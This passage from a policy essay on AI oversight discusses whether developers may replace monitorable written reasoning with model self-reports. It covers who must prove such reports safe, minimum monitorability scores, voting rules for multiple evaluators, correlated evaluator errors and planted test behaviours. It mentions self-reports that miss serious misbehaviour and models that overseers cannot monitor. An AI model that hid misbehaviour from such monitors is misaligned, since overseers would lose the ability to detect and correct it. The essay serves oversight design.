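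A legislature could hold developers liable for certain kinds of damage regardless of the model's reasoning, much as the law treats some dangerous products. That would compensate victims and encourage developers to be careful. But it wouldn't show how to prevent the next incident, and no payment could make up for a catastrophe.

### Who has to prove what?

The developer should have to show that self-reports are safe, as the FDA requires drug companies to do for new drugs, because the developer has the model, the data and most of the expected profit. This burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, as it will probably be for some time. Withholding information would then weaken the developer's case, whereas it would help the developer if critics had to show that self-reports are unsafe.

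The standard could vary with what the model does. A judge might accept the developer's word on minor points for an assistant that sorts documents, but should count only evidence it has examined firsthand for agents with access to important systems. Commercial secrets needn't prevent this. OpenAI could have shown Redwood the scale of its training in confidence, and Redwood could have published its conclusion without the number. A developer that refuses even confidential access should expect the judge to assume the worst.

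A fair objection is that this burden of proof protects written reasoning even as that method gets worse. A developer that couldn't quite prove that self-reports revealed more might have to keep written reasoning that revealed little. Requiring every model to meet a minimum monitorability score would answer this objection, because the burden would then fall on anyone who wanted to run a model that overseers couldn't monitor, whether it reasoned in writing or silently.

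### When judges disagree

Several judges are safer than one, but they need a rule for combining their verdicts. Suppose three judges each approve an inadequate case 20% of the time and reject an adequate one 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If approval requires two votes, they will approve about 10% of inadequate cases and 90% of adequate ones. If it requires all three, they will approve only 0.8% of inadequate cases, but just 51% of adequate ones.

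The stricter rule is easier to defend when the decision is whether to give up written reasoning. A developer that is turned down can gather more evidence and try again, but a mistaken approval may be very hard to reverse. Each dissenter should have to name a test that would change their verdict, so that one stubborn judge can't block every design.

The calculation makes both rules look more reliable than they would be, because the judges' mistakes wouldn't be independent. Apollo, METR and a regulator could all rely on the same company's description of the training data, and if that description was wrong, they could all be wrong. They would do better to collect some of their evidence separately, with each planting its own behaviours in the model and not telling the others what they are.

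Some disagreements would remain even if every judge trusted the same data. Two evaluators might agree that self-reports miss between 2% and 6% of serious misbehaviour but disagree about whether that is acceptable. More testing can narrow the range, but it can't determine how much risk the public should bear. Evaluators can report what they found and what they couldn't check. A public authority that has the legal power to refuse and is accountable for the result should decide whether to accept the remaining risk.
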